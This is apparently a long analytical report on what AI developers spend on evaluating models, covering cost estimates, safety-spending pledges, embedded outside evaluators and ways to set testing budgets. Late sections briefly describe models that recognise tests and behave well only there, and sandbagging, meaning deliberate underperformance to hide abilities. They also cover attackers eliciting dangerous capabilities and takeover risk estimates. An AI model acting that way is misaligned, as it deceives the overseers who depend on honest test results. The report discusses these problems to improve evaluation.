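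Published benchmark prices are what outsiders pay, but the filing does help estimate Anthropic's own cost. Anthropic's cost of serving customers was about 15% of its revenue. If running a benchmark costs Anthropic the same fraction of the list price, $1.6 million of benchmark runs would cost it about $230,000. Human testing would still cost $500,000, so its share of the evaluation bill would rise from about a quarter to about two thirds. This estimate is rough because revenue includes subscriptions and the cost of a token varies between models. The list price may also be closer to the true cost when computing is scarce, because chips that run a benchmark could have earned money serving customers instead. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had.

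Totals are also growing so fast that a percentage goes out of date within months. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An evaluation budget of $20 million a year would have been 4.6% of the 2023 figure, but would be 0.05% of the third-quarter 2026 figure, annualized. At Epoch's estimated growth rate, a developer in Anthropic's position would have to quadruple its evaluation spending every year to keep the share constant. It can expand automated testing that fast, but the supply of qualified doctors for human evaluation doesn't quadruple every year.

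### Olmo 3, the best-documented case

Olmo 3 is far smaller than the leading companies' models, but its developers published much more about how they made it. Morrison and colleagues found that 82.2% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours used for training-related work went to development (experiments, failed runs and the search for good settings) and 17.8% to the final runs. In an earlier project that focused on pre-training, the development share was about 50%.

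The difference comes mainly from the number of stages. Pre-training is one long run, and experiments took 68.5% of its hours. Every post-training stage needs its own data and settings, and experiments took over 91% of the hours in each. Development took 10 to 13 times as much computing as the final runs in reinforcement learning, and about 33 times as much in preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues* gives a similar range of 10 to 100 times for post-training in general. It adds that the Tülu 3 team, working on an earlier post-training project, ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on seven-billion-parameter models before it had its final model.

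The 82.2% includes training as well as evaluation, because an experiment usually means training a model and then testing it. In most experiments, the training probably costs more. Morrison and colleagues divide the hours by training stage, so their figures don't separate the tests from the training runs.

*A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use*, a summary of work by Morrison and colleagues, lists the stages as percentages of all GPU-hours, including synthetic data generation, but the list adds up to only 93.2%. The missing 6.8% is probably reinforcement learning, though a reader could mistake it for evaluation. The summary gives 3.8% for reinforcement learning, while Morrison and colleagues put it at about 1.4 million hours, or 10.6% of the total, and the difference between those two figures equals the missing share.

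The Olmo 3 report comes closer to an answer. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Ettinger and colleagues write that post-training and repeated checkpoint evaluations used "a non-trivial share" of the GPU-hours, but they don't give a percentage. They do give times for the first part of post-training, when they trained four versions of the model in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging versions and confirming which one to keep.

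Those 12 hours were a quarter of the stage. Evaluation in that interval cost at most about $25,000, or 0.9% of the $2.75 million, because the 12 hours also included merging and may not have occupied the whole cluster. But the developers also evaluated the model between other stages, and the 56 days don't include the research on smaller models that produced the recipe. The report says that evaluation took a larger proportion of computing in post-training, partly because a reasoning model writes such long answers. So evaluation probably took more than 1% of the computing for this run, but the published times don't show how much more.

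### When testing costs more than training

Evaluating a small model can cost more than training it. Pythia is a set of 16 language models that the research group EleutherAI released so that others could study how models change as they learn. It came with 154 checkpoints of each model. Testing every checkpoint of one model costs more than training that model if each test costs more than 1/154, or 0.65%, of the training cost. For a model that cost $10,000 to train, that is $65 per test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* quotes a 2024 study that made the same point about Pythia, and concludes that evaluation becomes the largest computing cost over a small model's whole development.

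That conclusion is too general. Pythia was designed for studying training, so testing every checkpoint made sense. A developer that only wants a good small model could test ten of the 154 checkpoints, and evaluation would then cost more than training only if each test cost, on average, more than 10% of the training.

Because of its design, The Well, the collection of physics simulations, takes more computing for evaluation than for training, the reverse of the usual ratio. Testing a new model design on it takes 80 training runs, one for each of five learning rates (a setting for how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of data) on each of 16 datasets. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* therefore puts evaluation at roughly a hundred times the computing of training.

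However, the ratio depends on what counts as evaluation. Four of the five runs on each dataset serve only to find the best learning rate, and the Olmo team would have counted those as development. By that definition, 16 runs are evaluation and 64 are development. The 80 runs are still a lot of computing for a university group, but the group would report a much smaller evaluation share.

### Teams that don't train a model at all

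Most people who build products with AI rent somebody else's model. They write instructions for it, connect it to their own data and check whether it does what they want. They spend nothing on training, so they can only measure evaluation spending as a share of the whole project's budget, not of a training budget.

hamel.dev's *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (2025) reports that 60% to 80% of development time in its authors' own projects went on error analysis and evaluation. Most of that was people reading outputs to understand what had gone wrong, not building automated checks. The page compares it to debugging, which programmers do all day without giving it a budget line.

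This is a share of working time on one group's projects, so it can't be compared with a share of computing. If five engineers spent half a year on an application, at a total cost of $500,000, and 70% of their time went to evaluation in this broad sense, evaluation would cost $350,000. That would be 0.35% of the cost of the medical developer's final training run.

The definition is also broader than the one a large developer would use. When an engineer reads 50 failed conversations, finds that the model has been misreading dates and corrects the instructions, hamel.dev counts the reading as error analysis. A company that trains models might record the same work as research, data quality or product development. If large developers counted it the same way as hamel.dev, their evaluation shares would be higher, particularly when measured in staff time.

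### What can be said about the largest developers

None of the spending breakdowns for OpenAI or Anthropic gives an evaluation share, and the range they allow is too wide to be useful. For example, about $0.5 billion of OpenAI's $5 billion in research and development computing in 2024 went on final training runs, so evaluation could have taken anything from almost nothing to most of the other $4.5 billion.

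Evaluation just before release probably took a small percentage of OpenAI's computing in 2024, unless its internal tests were far more expensive than the published ones. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calls evaluation a "rounding error" for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. That is fair for any single benchmark, since a $9,500 run of PaperBench is at most 0.02% of such a budget. It is less obviously true of all the evaluation a developer does before release, which may include repeated runs, long attempts by agents, expert graders and months of red teaming. But 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing would have cost $500 million, as much as about 240 evaluations like the medical developer's, and OpenAI released far fewer models than that.

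Developers could plausibly spend more on testing during development than on all pre-release evaluation, but no published figure from a frontier developer shows whether they do. A large developer may run thousands of experiments, each with its own tests, and run the same tests on every checkpoint of a long training run. Such testing was substantial enough at Olmo's scale for its developers to mention it, and reasoning models and agents have made each test longer.

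Some evaluation doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. For example, the British government pays for the 24,000 attempts AISI makes at its benchmarks, and Arena's visitors vote for free. A developer can therefore spend a small share of its budget on evaluation even though its model is heavily tested, and a large share doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has examined the model.

Developers could produce the missing figure without much trouble. A large computing job already has an owner and a project name, and the company could add a label for evaluation. Morrison and colleagues offer their own stage-by-stage account as evidence that such reporting is practical even for several models. Anthropic must already divide its shared computing between customers and research to prepare its accounts. A useful disclosure would give separate dollar amounts for evaluation computing, staff and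 payments to raters, along with the cost of the final training run and total research spending, so that readers could calculate whichever share they wanted.

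## Shares and duties that have been proposed, pledged or required

Nobody outside the large developers knows what share of their spending goes to evaluation, but there are public proposals for how much should go to safety. In 2023, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 22 other experts called for at least a third of research and development budgets to go to safety, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised a fifth of the computing it had secured by then. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts of AI progress, proposed legal minimums for US companies in *How to pace the US frontier*.

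| Proposer | Figure | Share of what | What counts | Binding? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and others | At least a third | AI research and development budgets of companies and governments | Safety and ethical use | No | Repeated in *Science* in 2024 |
| OpenAI | 20% | Computing secured by July 2023, over four years | Research on aligning superintelligence | Public pledge | The main team got far less, according to press reports |
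| AI Futures Project | At least 70% | All of a company's computing | Running models for outside customers | Would be law | Proposal only |
| AI Futures Project | At least 25%, starting near 5% | All of a company's computing | Published safety research, or computing donated to safety nonprofits | Would be law | Proposal only |

The safety figures cover much more than evaluation, including research on training models to behave well and understanding their internal workings. No prominent proposal seems to set a minimum share for evaluation alone. A developer could therefore meet any of these targets while doing very little testing. If the medical developer put a third of its $220 million in development compute into safety, that would be $73 million, and its $2.1 million evaluation would account for less than 3% of it.

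The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. A quarter of all computing can be more than a third of a research budget. If 70% of computing goes to customers, only 30% is left for research, and giving safety a quarter of all computing would take 83% of research computing. That is two and a half times the share that Bengio and Hinton asked for.

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors described the one-third share they proposed as comparable to funding for capabilities, although it could leave twice as much for everything else. They listed better evaluation among their research problems because developers had discovered some of their models' abilities only during training or well after release. They also wanted regulators to test advanced systems before release for abilities such as breaking into computers. They didn't propose a separate budget for either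 the research or the testing. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, argued that current risks didn't call for such urgent measures.

### What became of OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made its pledge when it announced Superalignment, a team meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount stayed fixed while the company's total grew.

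It was also unclear how to calculate the amount. A source told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it at the end. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, the team would have had 20,000 throughout on the first reading and 5,000 on the second. If the company had a million chips by the last year, those would be 2% and 0.5% of its total.

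All of Kahn's half-dozen sources said the team got nothing close to the promised share. Executives set computing budgets every quarter and routinely rejected the team's requests for more chips in between. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't comment, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team's share was 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

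OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. The announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI pledged the computing to aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If all safety work counts, OpenAI can include tests it would have run anyway on whatever model it is about to release. The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet say that OpenAI has broken the literal promise, and nobody will be able to check it then without figures from the company.

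Evaluation may even have benefited from the change of plan. When the team broke up, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that Kahn summarises as more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. A single percentage for safety would not show this shift from theory to testing.

A more recent 20% figure from OpenAI measures something different. According to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, OpenAI expects its new monitoring system to add about 20% to the computing used by the model runs it monitors. If those runs took half of the company's computing, monitoring would add 10% to the total. OpenAI requires this monitoring during training and some evaluations, so not all of the added computing is for evaluation.

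### Relabelling, and publication as a remedy

A minimum share gives developers a reason to relabel development work as safety testing. Suppose the medical developer tests 100 checkpoints to find the best training data. A script sends questions to the model and records the scores, as it would in a safety test. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running one, but this doesn't help much, because evaluating a model, serving customers and generating synthetic data all involve running it. An auditor would need to know why the developer ran the test, which may have been both to choose training data and to check safety.

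The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to separate safety research from capability research, partly because most research is a mixture of both. It would require companies to publish whatever they count towards the safety minimum, including the code, with some exceptions approved in advance. A company that used its safety computing to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would mainly check that it had published the work, and wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety.

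A company with $1 billion of computing a year would have $50 million left for everything else, including training, after setting aside $700 million for customers and $250 million for published safety research. If it kept its results private, testing 100 checkpoints on the medical developer's 20 benchmarks, which cost $20 million, would use 40% of that $50 million. If it published them, the tests could come out of the $250 million instead, but competitors would see how its models had improved during training and which tests it relied on.

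Publication suits evaluation less well than most safety research, because developers could train on published test questions, and red teamers' successful attacks, once published, could help people misuse the model. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for more redactions case by case. That would protect a good test, but auditors would again have to make some of the difficult judgements that publication is supposed to spare them. Publication would not guarantee useful work either. A company could run the same easy test many times and publish every score, although everyone could see that it had done so.

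The AI Futures Project has doubts about its plan, which it worked out in about a week. Companies might keep their production code out of published experiments, which would make the research less relevant to the models people use. Genuine safety research can also make models more capable. In its projections, the group assumes that the 25% would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of computing on them directly. It therefore suggests starting at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities, and raising the share once the rules work. It thinks another approach might work equally well, in which auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company's models would gain from it.

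The minimum share for customers has loopholes too. A company could sell computing to an outside firm, have it generate training data and buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data. A developer could still evaluate models within the customers' share. For example, it could give half its users a new model and half the old one, then count how many in each group come back, using the same computing to serve customers and test the models.

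A 70% minimum would be a drastic change, since serving customers, including free users, accounted for at most 34% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026. The AI Futures Project is confident about such strong limits only once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030, going by their median forecasts. Until then, it wants companies and the government to test a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

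### Duties without a percentage

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires developers that sign to give their evaluation teams suitable expertise, enough time, and enough computing for long and repeated runs. These developers must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires evaluation of the most powerful models.

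Because the Code doesn't set a share, a developer gains nothing by relabelling capability research as evaluation. But it is hard to decide how much evaluation is enough. An auditor could check whether agents' scores were still rising when the agents reached the token limit, or whether a trial was large enough to detect the effect being studied. Those checks would be a better guide to whether the evaluation was adequate than a percentage would.

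In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to build a national framework on Illinois's audit law, SB 315, and on laws in California and New York. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the safety rules, including their own published safety frameworks. The auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but a developer that promised little can pass with little testing unless the law sets a higher standard.

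OpenAI also proposes that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The amount of testing would therefore depend on how much money Congress gave CAISI.

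*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote about preparing safety cases before large training runs. A developer starts with the claim it wants to make and works out what evidence it needs, so the cost depends on the claim. One cheap benchmark might show that a model can't write working code at all. Showing that a model doesn't double beginners' success in a virus laboratory might require a trial with more than 600 people, judging by the success rates Hong and colleagues observed.

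A developer that must make a convincing case has less reason to care which spending it classifies as evaluation. But it has a reason to choose favourable evidence, and unless someone outside the company can reject the case, the developer decides whether it is good enough.

The AI Futures Project would eventually give that decision to outsiders. Assessors with employee-level access would each estimate a company's risk over a coming period, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit. In the group's example, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. The rule might cut that to about 40%, which the group translates into an average limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies.

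The AI Futures Project considers this the best of its proposals if assessors do it well, because it rewards a company for anything that lowers risk. A fixed share of computing would add most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the group thinks time is less valuable. But assessors have no past takeovers against which to check an estimate of 1% a month, and companies would press them for lower numbers. A government could also use such judgements to punish a company it disliked. It is easier to prove that a company missed a computing minimum than that an assessor was biased.

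### Outside evaluators with a desk inside

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Altman then promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic began giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access in October. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing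 the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest so far with reinforcement learning. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

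These terms give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

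The restrictions make relabelling harder to detect. An evaluator who can read a team's messages and talk to its members could find out whether they ran a test to decide on a release or to choose training data, while one who sees only selected checkpoints and results would have to rely on the company's account. Zvi also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They therefore couldn't be used to enforce a pledged share of spending, even if OpenAI had pledged one.

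Longer visits should at least improve the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recalls that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

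Both companies' programmes are voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but that agreement isn't legally enforceable either.

### Who pays the evaluators

Staff for these programmes cost little by a large developer's standards. At $330,000 a year each, the typical pay in Cottier and colleagues' estimates, METR's six people at Anthropic would cost about $2 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every hour in the first half of 2026. Secrecy has been harder to negotiate. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

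METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens, so it has to pay its staff with money from elsewhere. A developer that dislikes a report can still decline to invite METR back, even though it has no fee to cut. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic bars evaluators from owning a stake in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. But people who need the company's computers, offices and permission to do their work hardly seem operationally independent of it.

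OpenAI gives Apollo and Transluce the tools and computing power for their tests, and its rules for assessors cover conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods. Goodfire looks the least independent of the four. Zvi compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

The conflict is more familiar in annual audits, where the developer hires the auditor and presumably pays it. An auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. The same problem arises when a developer hires an outside evaluator to comply with the EU Code. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework would have CAISI certify the organisations that carry out technical assessments, and give grants to new ones. Certification could keep out incompetent assessors, but a developer could still pick the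 most lenient certified one. Grants would make assessors less dependent on developers' money. CAISI's own tests wouldn't depend on that money at all, but politicians would control their budget.

The AI Futures Project doesn't settle who would pay the auditors it proposes, who would have much more power than today's evaluators. If an auditor's finding could force a company to stop training a model, the company would have a strong reason to want a friendly auditor. The government could assign the auditors itself and charge each developer a fee in proportion to the computing that developer uses. Developers would still bear the cost, but they couldn't reward a lenient auditor or replace a strict one.

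## How to decide how much to spend on evaluation

A law or a pledge may set a minimum, but a developer still has to choose a budget. It could set the budget at a fixed share of training costs. It could keep testing until another dollar of testing prevents less than a dollar of harm, or put as much effort into its tests as a determined attacker would put into misusing the model. These approaches can lead to very different budgets for the same model.

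### A fixed share of training spending

The case for spending a fixed share of the training budget on evaluation is that more expensive training runs tend to produce more capable models, which attract more users and can do more damage. The testing budget should therefore grow with the training budget, and a developer that can spend $100 million on a run can afford a few percent more to check the result. The rule is simple to audit, since an auditor needs only the two totals and a definition of each. It also saves evaluators from arguing for every test, the way OpenAI's Superalignment team had to argue for more chips.

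The cost of a test depends on how many tasks it has and how long they take, not on what the model cost to train. A developer that spent 2% of the cost of its final training run on evaluation would have $200,000 after a $10 million run, and the clinicians' 1,500 comparisons would use $130,000 of that. After a $1 billion run, it would have $20 million, enough to run PaperBench about 2,100 times. The comparisons would be equally precise in both cases, because precision depends on the number of questions and raters.

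A fixed share also ties the evaluation budget to how efficiently the developer trains. If the developer found a way to train the same model at half the cost, its evaluation budget would halve too, although the model would be just as risky.

A minimum amount plus a smaller percentage would solve part of this problem. If the rule were $1 million plus 1% of the cost of the final run, the developer with the $10 million run would spend $1.1 million and the one with the $1 billion run would spend $11 million. The rule would still be easy to check, but its numbers would be arbitrary. A fixed share helps stop a developer from cutting its tests when a release is late, but it can't be used to work out how much testing a model needs.

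### Spending until another dollar isn't worth it

To decide how much to spend on testing, the developer needs to estimate the harm that testing would prevent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the new medical model has a serious defect, such as a tendency to recommend a dangerous combination of drugs. Releasing the model with that defect would cost $2 billion in injuries, compensation and lost business, so the expected loss is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million.

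Suppose also that if the defect exists, a testing budget of B finds it with probability 1 − e^(−B/$5 million). Early tests then find the most, and each further test adds less:

| Testing budget | Chance of finding the defect | Expected loss left | Loss prevented by the last $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | $100 million | |
| $5 million | 63% | $36.8 million | $63.2 million |
| $10 million | 86% | $13.5 million | $23.3 million |
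| $15 million | 95% | $5.0 million | $8.6 million |
| $20 million | 98% | $1.8 million | $3.1 million |

The last $5 million in the table prevents only $3.1 million of expected loss, so the developer should stop before spending it. To find the exact point, it adds the testing budget to the expected loss left, in millions of dollars:

total cost = B + 100 × e^(−B/5)

This total is lowest when another dollar of testing prevents exactly one dollar of loss, which happens when 20 × e^(−B/5) = 1. The best budget is therefore 5 × ln 20, or about $15 million. In general, if p is the chance of a defect, L is the loss it would cause and k sets how fast testing finds it ($5 million here), then:

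best budget = k × ln(pL/k)

If pL is no larger than k, testing isn't worth paying for.

The best evaluation budget is $15 million whether training costs $100 million or $1 billion, because the formula doesn't include the cost of training. That is 15% of the smaller run's cost and 1.5% of the larger one's. If the $1 billion model could cause ten times the loss, the best budget would rise only to $26.5 million, or 2.6% of the run's cost. At the original loss, the $2.1 million evaluation from the earlier example would be far too small. It would have a 34% chance of finding the defect, and another dollar of testing would still prevent about $13 of expected loss.

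This calculation assumes that tests never raise a false alarm, that the developer can fix any defect it finds and pays nothing to do so, and that enough testing would find almost any defect. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best budget |
|---|---|
| Original example | $15.0 million |
| The chance of a defect is 1% | $6.9 million |
| The defect would cost $20 billion | $26.5 million |
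| Testing takes four times as much money to find as much (k is $20 million) | $32.2 million |
| Testing takes 20 times as much money (k is $100 million) | Nothing |
| Fixing the defect costs $500 million | $13.5 million |
| False alarms, rising with testing towards 10% of sound models, cost $200 million each | $13.9 million |
| Half of all defects are of a kind the tests can't find | $11.5 million |
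| The developer would bear only a tenth of the loss | $3.5 million |

As tests become less productive, the best evaluation budget rises at first, because the developer has to buy more of them. It eventually falls, because the tests prevent too little harm for the money.

Nobody knows the chance of a defect or what it would cost, but the budget doesn't have to be exactly right. Spending either half or twice the best amount would raise the total cost from $20 million to about $30 million, which is still much less than the $100 million expected loss without testing.

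The developer can also measure how quickly its tests find defects by having someone outside the testing team plant some in a copy of the model. If the team found seven of 20 planted defects for $2 million, k would be about $4.6 million. The true k is probably higher, because real defects may be harder to find than planted ones.

A more serious problem is that the best budget for very large losses depends on how quickly further testing reduces the chance of missing a defect once the easy ones have been found. If the defect could cost $1 trillion, the formula gives a best budget of only about $46 million, because it assumes that this chance keeps shrinking quickly. If the chance is instead k/(k + B), which shrinks more slowly, the best budget for the trillion-dollar loss is $495 million, while the best budget in the original example barely changes, from $15 million to $17 million. A developer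 can't tell from its first few million dollars of testing which curve applies, so the calculation is a much better guide for ordinary product defects than for catastrophes.

The last row of the table shows another weakness. If most of the harm falls on patients and the developer pays for only a tenth of it, the best budget for the company is $3.5 million, which leaves a 50% chance of missing the defect and is far too little for everyone else. Liability law could make the developer pay for more of the harm, but no company could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, which is a reason for regulators to have a say in how much testing is enough.

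### Matching the most determined attacker

For dangerous abilities, the developer can ask what a determined attacker could get the model to do, instead of putting a price on a catastrophe. Answering this takes good elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability in a test, for example by improving the prompts, adding tools or training the model further on the task. If the developer does less of this work than an attacker would, it will underestimate the danger.

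An attacker may not need much money to improve a model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to improve a model after its initial training and expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means that the improved model performs as well as an unimproved one trained with five times as much compute. Most of the improvements they could measure had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

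For example, teaching a model to answer factual questions with a web browser gave a gain of more than 13 and took about 0.01% of the model's training compute, which would be $10,000 for a $100 million model. Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions gave a gain of more than 26 on a maths test, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most gains were narrow, so a browser that helps with factual questions may not help with anything else. The models are also old, and developers now build reasoning, tools and agent software into their products, which may leave less for an attacker to add.

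Newer evidence supports the general point but doesn't update those figures. In AISI's 2026 cyber tests, all ten models were still improving at the highest token limit, and the falling prices that Cottier describes mean more attackers can afford such long attempts.

Developers and regulators have largely accepted the principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the features that developers' policies share. The EU Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and to test the model with the kinds of tools that ordinary users will have. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) ties the resources for elicitation to those of the relevant attackers.

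These documents don't turn the principle into a budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores a policy with almost the same wording as Microsoft's at 75%, and calls for more detail on the resources attackers are assumed to have and the amount of computing used for the extra training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers have reported with the Code's requirements. It records flexible token limits in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in some tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

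Five attempts may be far too few. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, a developer that tries it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no success. It would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. AISI's cyber tasks cost $10 per attempt on average, so 3,000 attempts would cost $30,000 for one task and about $2.1 million for all 71. An attacker with a month and a way to recognise success could make the same 3,000 attempts on just the task that mattered to them.

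To set a budget, the developer has to describe the attacker. The Code does this in its rules on protecting models from theft, where one group of attackers is roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If the developer used the same description for people who want to misuse its model, and took "several months" to mean four, it would need about 870 working days of expert time. Paying ten experts for four months at $330,000 a year each would cost $1.1 million. Finishing the work in 20 business days would take more than 40 experts.

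Even that may not be enough, because there may be thousands of real attackers, who can keep trying for years and use methods that nobody has invented yet. But the developer can test a version without safeguards, look inside the model and train it directly on the dangerous task. Attackers who can only send prompts to the finished product can't do any of this. If the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), attackers can do all of it on their own computers, and the developer can't take the model back.

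A developer that keeps control of its model can retest it as methods improve. Microsoft repeats its basic tests at least every six months to look for gains from further training and new tools. It also runs them when it fine-tunes a model with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The regular tests matter because the cheap improvements in the 2023 review would have fallen far below that threshold.

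Davidson and colleagues also suggest a safety buffer, with protections introduced before a model reaches the level of ability thought to be dangerous. A developer could estimate how well a model with five times the training compute would perform and choose protections to suit that model. The buffer would help with improvements made after testing, but the developer would also have to guess how large to make it.

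Matching an attacker's spending is a poor rule for most of the medical developer's testing, because its system is more likely to fail when a patient leaves out an important symptom than when someone spends a million euros attacking it. For failures like the missed symptom, the developer can compare the cost of testing with the expected loss. It can keep the attacker's standard for a few abilities that could cause very serious harm.

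### What a larger budget can't buy

A developer with the right budget may still be unable to spend it well. Qualified experts are scarce, as the medical developer's five-week wait for its clinicians showed, and some work takes a minimum amount of time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. The clinicians' comparisons would take 25 business days, and the eight-week laboratory trial took about 40, not counting recruitment.

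Under the Code, a developer that searches early but can't find a qualified outside evaluator may go ahead without one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but a model can also reach the market with less outside testing for reasons unrelated to its safety.

Outside evaluators, by contrast, may have the money and staff to study the model properly but not the permission. Under the Code, developers must give them suitable access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Only the developer can provide these, and it may have security reasons for limiting who sees them.

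Spending more helps least when the test measures the wrong thing. Suppose the medical model gives dangerous advice in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 90% of test conversations as tests and gives no dangerous advice in those. Testers will then see dangerous advice in only 0.1% of their conversations. Increasing the number of test conversations from 1,000 to 100,000 will measure that 0.1% much more precisely, but the result will still be a tenth of the real rate.

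A model may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code counts this as deception and requires developers to minimise the risk. The AI Futures Project worries that companies might train their models to do badly if strong results triggered stricter rules. It thinks regulators could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having AI auditors review the company's research for signs of sandbagging. If a little extra training raises the score a lot, the model probably had the ability already.

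That check works best for abilities. It is harder to test whether a model will behave well when it detects no sign of being watched, because training it to behave well in the test may teach it to recognize the test. The developer would do better to spend its next million dollars making tests resemble real use, or finding out whether the model can distinguish the two, than running the same test more often.

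In the expected-loss example, if the tests miss half of all defects however much the developer spends, the best testing budget is $11.5 million. About $55 million of expected loss remains at that budget, and $50 million of it comes from the defects that the tests can't find. The developer needs other protections against those, such as a limited release or a pharmacist who checks every prescription.

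### The case for spending less

Testing a finished model before release also makes users wait for it, which adds to the cost of testing. Suppose testing costs $500,000 a day and each day of delay costs another $500,000 in lost services. Each dollar spent on testing then costs two dollars in total, and the best budget in the original example falls from $15 million to $11.5 million. If the lost services are worth $1.5 million a day, it falls to about $8 million.

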